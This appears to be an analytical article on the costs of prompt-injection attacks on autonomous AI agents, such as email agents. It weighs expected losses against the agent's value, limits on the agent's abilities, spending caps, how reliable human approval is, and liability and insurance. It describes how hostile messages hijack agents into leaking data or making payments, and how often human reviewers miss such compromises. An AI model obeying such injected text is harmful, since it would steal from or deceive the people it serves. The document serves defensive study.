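Herley suggested using decoys to waste attackers' effort, but they could also measure how often attacks occur. If 1,000 decoy agents ran for a year without receiving a serious attack, we could be 95% confident that similar agents receive, on average, fewer than about three serious attacks per 1,000 agents a year. Decoys would still miss attackers who choose particular people, such as executives or the owners of large cryptocurrency wallets. To find those attacks, developers and their customers would have to search the records of real agents for payments, messages and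 file transfers that no user had requested.

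## What follows for someone deploying an autonomous agent?

A company can estimate what prose attacks on an agent will cost it in a year and compare that figure with what the agent saves. The estimate is useful for untargeted attacks, but a low average success rate is little protection against an attacker who targets the company and keeps trying. Limiting what the agent can do helps in both cases because it caps the loss from a successful attack.

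### The expected loss of an email agent

Let H be the number of hostile inputs an agent reads in a year, p the chance that each one succeeds and L the average loss per success. The expected yearly loss is

H p L.

The agent is worth running if its yearly value is greater than this loss plus the cost of protection.

Suppose a company's email agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and each successful attack costs $50,000. The agent would then read 36.5 hostile messages a year. These numbers are assumptions, but the indirect injection contest measured p, the attack success rate, at 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The expected loss is about $9,100 a year at the lower rate and $155,000 at the higher one.

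If the agent saves 15 seconds per message for an employee whose time costs $50 an hour, it is worth about $76,000 a year. The company would gain from running it at 0.5% but lose money at 8.5%. It could add a design like CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions but left about 13 more tasks in every 100 unfinished even with the strongest models. A similar drop in completed tasks would cost the company about $10,000 a year. If the design stopped almost every attack, it would save far more than it cost at 8.5%, but at 0.5% it would cost slightly more than the loss it prevented.

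All three inputs are uncertain. H is the hardest to estimate, because the searches for injected text covered public web pages, not private email. If one message in a million were hostile, the expected losses would fall to about $91 and $1,550. The values of p could be far too low, since they include contestants' failed experiments. If every hostile message contained a finished attack that worked half the time, the expected loss would be over $900,000.

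Losses also vary from year to year around the average. At a 0.5% success rate, the company can expect one successful attack about every five and a half years, so most years cost nothing and an occasional one costs $50,000. If the other assumptions hold, the chance of a year without a breach is about 83% at 0.5% and 4% at 8.5%. A year with no known breach is therefore some evidence that the risk is low, provided the company would have noticed one.

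### One determined attacker

Suppose one person sends the same agent 200 attacks, each with a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. Even if the attacker stops after the first success, that campaign alone has an expected cost of about $32,000, more than three times the yearly loss from stray attacks. The attacker would spend about $167 on labour for all 200 attempts, at one minute each and $50 an hour.

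The true chance may be lower, because successes in tests tend to cluster in a few scenarios, but it can still be high. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A determined attacker who knows which agent the company uses can also practise on a copy, which raises p. L is likely to be higher too, because they probably chose the company for something valuable it has. The 0.5% rate therefore describes the agent's risk from an average sender and may understate its risk from a targeted attack.

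Willison writes that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". He was responding to an article in The Economist that compared AI security with Victorian engineering. Victorian engineers built in extra strength because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Such redundancy works well against random faults, but an attacker searches for a combination of faults that will let an attack through.

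The company can limit the number of attempts by watching for them and blocking the sender. Blocking the sender after 20 messages would reduce the chance of a breach from 63% to about 10%. An attacker who used many addresses would be harder to block.

### Removing one of three abilities

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs it to read hostile text, reach private data and send that data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users never to combine these three abilities. An email agent usually has all three, because it reads messages from strangers, has access to a private mailbox and can send replies.

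Willison lists many products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks. The makers promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. People who connect tools from several makers cannot rely on such a fix, because no single maker controls the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. The last ability is broader than the one in Willison's warning because it includes actions like deleting a file or paying an invoice, which can do harm without revealing any data. An agent that needs all three abilities should not work without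 supervision.

Meta applies the rule to an email agent. Each way of complying gives up something different:

| Ability removed | How the agent works | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | It reads only messages from trusted senders | Help with messages from new customers |
| Reaching private data | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | Answers based on earlier messages or customer records |
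| Acting freely | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks the draft | Immediate replies to everyone else |

For the company in the example, preventing the agent from reading outside messages would remove most of its value, since reading them is its job. Restricting what it sends would keep most of the time savings. Neither restriction is perfect. For instance, a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text or may have lost control of their account.

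An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works only if the text it read earlier can no longer do harm. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) warns that a compromise can persist in conversation history and cached responses and spread to later interactions. An agent that saves notes on a stranger's email and reads them the next day with wider access has in effect combined the two sessions.

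David C recommends another principle, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's accounts, because the stranger has none. But the agent also could not check a customer's order and reply in a single step.

OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but a prompt injection can still make an answer wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said losing some functions was worthwhile for people at elevated risk but that the mode was not meant for everyone. Willison welcomed it because it does not depend on another model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably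 stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Restrictions written in ordinary code can have gaps too. Anthropic limits which web addresses Claude's chat assistant may open, but Ayush Paul found an exception that an attacker could use to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception, but there may be others.

### Spending caps and reversible actions

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds each customer can receive. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls a person in the same job would be subject to and to apply them to the agent.

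In the email example, suppose a cap on each payment reduces the loss per successful attack from $50,000 to $1,000. At an 8.5% success rate, the expected yearly loss falls from $155,000 to about $3,100, which is less than the $9,100 for the more robust model without a cap. Even if all 36.5 hostile messages succeeded, the company would lose $36,500. An attacker could still collect many small payments, so the company also needs a limit on the total per day or month. The drawback is that larger payments have to wait for a person to approve them.

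Willison similarly recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that do not run live services and that have strict spending limits. A spending limit does not reduce the damage from a stolen customer list, so the company would also have to limit how many records the agent can open.

Making actions reversible also reduces L. An agent could move files to an archive instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them. These measures require extra storage and delay messages. They also work only if the company notices the mistake in time, and Meta took more than six weeks to discover the Instagram breach.

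Most agent actions may already be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A person who had to approve only those would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. An email agent would probably need approval more often, since Anthropic counts emailing a customer as an irreversible action.

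### How carefully do people review approvals?

Asking a person to approve each risky action seems to keep the agent's full abilities, but it is a weaker check than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

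Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake could not hurt them. Anthropic was also making the case for a product change. Its data on real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

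People do better when reviewing is their main task and the request contains the right information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent had put raw invoice data into the file it was about to send. The tool and recipient were both permitted, so an ordinary request did not reveal the problem.

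Each volunteer used one of four designs. The most detailed one showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and its combined effect, with links to the evidence. The last two columns below apply the results to the email agent, assuming that p is 8.5%, that the agent makes 100 requests a day and that every attack has to pass one of them.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Yearly review cost | Expected loss remaining |
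|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | $8,300 | $85,300 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | $11,900 | $67,200 |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | $19,600 | $50,400 |
| Combined effect with evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | $16,800 | $37,500 |

The best screen costs about $8,500 a year more than the simplest one and prevents almost $48,000 more in losses. At a success rate of 0.5%, the same review would cost $16,800 and prevent less than $7,000 in losses. The best screen's advantage over the full log may also be due to chance. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

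Even the volunteers with the simplest screen refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. A likely reason is that half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had reason to be suspicious. Someone who approves 100 harmless requests a day will probably pay less attention to the next one. If human approval stopped only 13.6% of attacks, the expected loss would fall only from $155,000 to $134,000.

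People also turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had permission to act without asking. The paper describes users who accept this risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of approval requests per session.

Experienced users may still be supervising an agent when they don't approve each action. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for the newer users. They seem to monitor the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is reasonable for catching ordinary mistakes, but it is less reliable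 against an attack that succeeds in seconds or leaves no visible sign.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such attacks by having 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive, apparently because they concentrated on how the agent worked rather than on what it produced. Warnings helped when they interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check, but a security notice alone often increased trust in the agent.

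These results favour a few detailed approvals over many quick ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people do object when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. More frequent approvals also remove much of the benefit of an autonomous agent. At businesses that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes, although the most productive people may have been the most likely to choose it.

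### A guarantee or a managed risk?

Some security specialists think that agents with valuable access should not read untrusted text until someone can guarantee their safety. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) quotes Bruce Schneier saying that he knows of no agentic system that is secure against these attacks. Willison accepts agents that read untrusted text, but only if they can't access private data or can't send it out.

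OpenAI treats the problem more like fraud. A shop whose customers sometimes lie to get refunds stays open, but it trains its staff, limits what they can give away and accepts some loss. By the same reasoning, a company can use an imperfect agent if the benefits exceed the expected loss. OpenAI also argues that filters often miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie without knowing the context. It therefore relies on limiting damage as well as on training.

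Both sides want limits that hold even when an attacker fools the model, but they disagree about whether a very low attack success rate can replace such a limit. Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and its auto mode announcement reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded in an outside test. Willison said he would love to believe this but wanted more independent confirmation. The attacks were written for an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode would hold up against an attacker who studies it.

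Card fraud is also easier to price than attacks on agents. Card companies have decades of loss records and can reverse many payments, and their customers make different mistakes. Companies running agents have few records, and thousands of agents may use the same model, so one new attack could work on many of them in the same week. An average loss based on a quiet period could then be far too low.

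The fraud approach makes sense for the capped email agent because the company could afford the losses even if every hostile message succeeded. It makes much less sense if the same agent can empty the payroll account. A 63% chance of losing $5 million to one persistent attacker is unacceptable even if most years pass without an attack. David C advises that a task may not suit a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

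### Who pays for a hijacked agent?

The developer has the most influence over p because it trains the model. The company deploying the agent largely determines L by choosing the agent's permissions. Users can reduce the risk by giving narrower instructions and logging in to fewer accounts, as OpenAI recommends for its Atlas browser. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a hijacked agent, that will often be the deployer, which can't retrain the model not to follow strangers' instructions but can add a spending cap in an afternoon.

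The Decoder argued that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams shifts responsibility to users when only the company can provide a technical fix. The experiments on approval support part of this criticism. If fewer than one person in ten notices a compromised agent, holding users responsible will prevent few attacks.

Contracts often make the developer responsible for little of the loss. Software suppliers commonly exclude indirect losses and limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the company in the example paid $10,000 a year for its model, such a clause would leave it with at least $40,000 of a $50,000 loss, even if the developer were at fault. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but an individual user usually can't.

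A deployer's contract with the developer does not protect it from claims by its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved an ordinary error, and a company whose agent was deceived by an outsider might have a better defence, particularly if it had taken reasonable precautions.

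Under payment law, who bears a loss depends on who authorised the transfer. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days. This limit generally does not apply to transfers made by someone the consumer gave access to. If an attacker tricks an agent into making a payment, the bank could argue that the customer authorised the payment by connecting the agent to the account, and the customer could reply that the attacker never had permission. Businesses have less protection and generally bear the loss if their bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure.

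The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. People harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files, so a company could not use it to recover a fraudulent payment.

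Insurance can spread a loss that contracts and the law leave with the deployer. An insurer has to charge at least the expected loss on average, so full cover for the email agent would cost more than $9,100 a year if 0.5% of attacks succeeded and more than $155,000 if 8.5% did. Insurers also have to consider many claims at once. If one attack worked against 1,000 insured companies that used the same model, the claims would total $50 million.

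Crime insurance often pays less when an employee is tricked into sending money than when a thief breaks into the system, and manipulating an agent may not clearly fit either case. A deployer that relies on insurance therefore needs a policy that explicitly covers payments and disclosures by a manipulated agent. An insurer could reasonably require spending caps in return, since they would limit its losses too.
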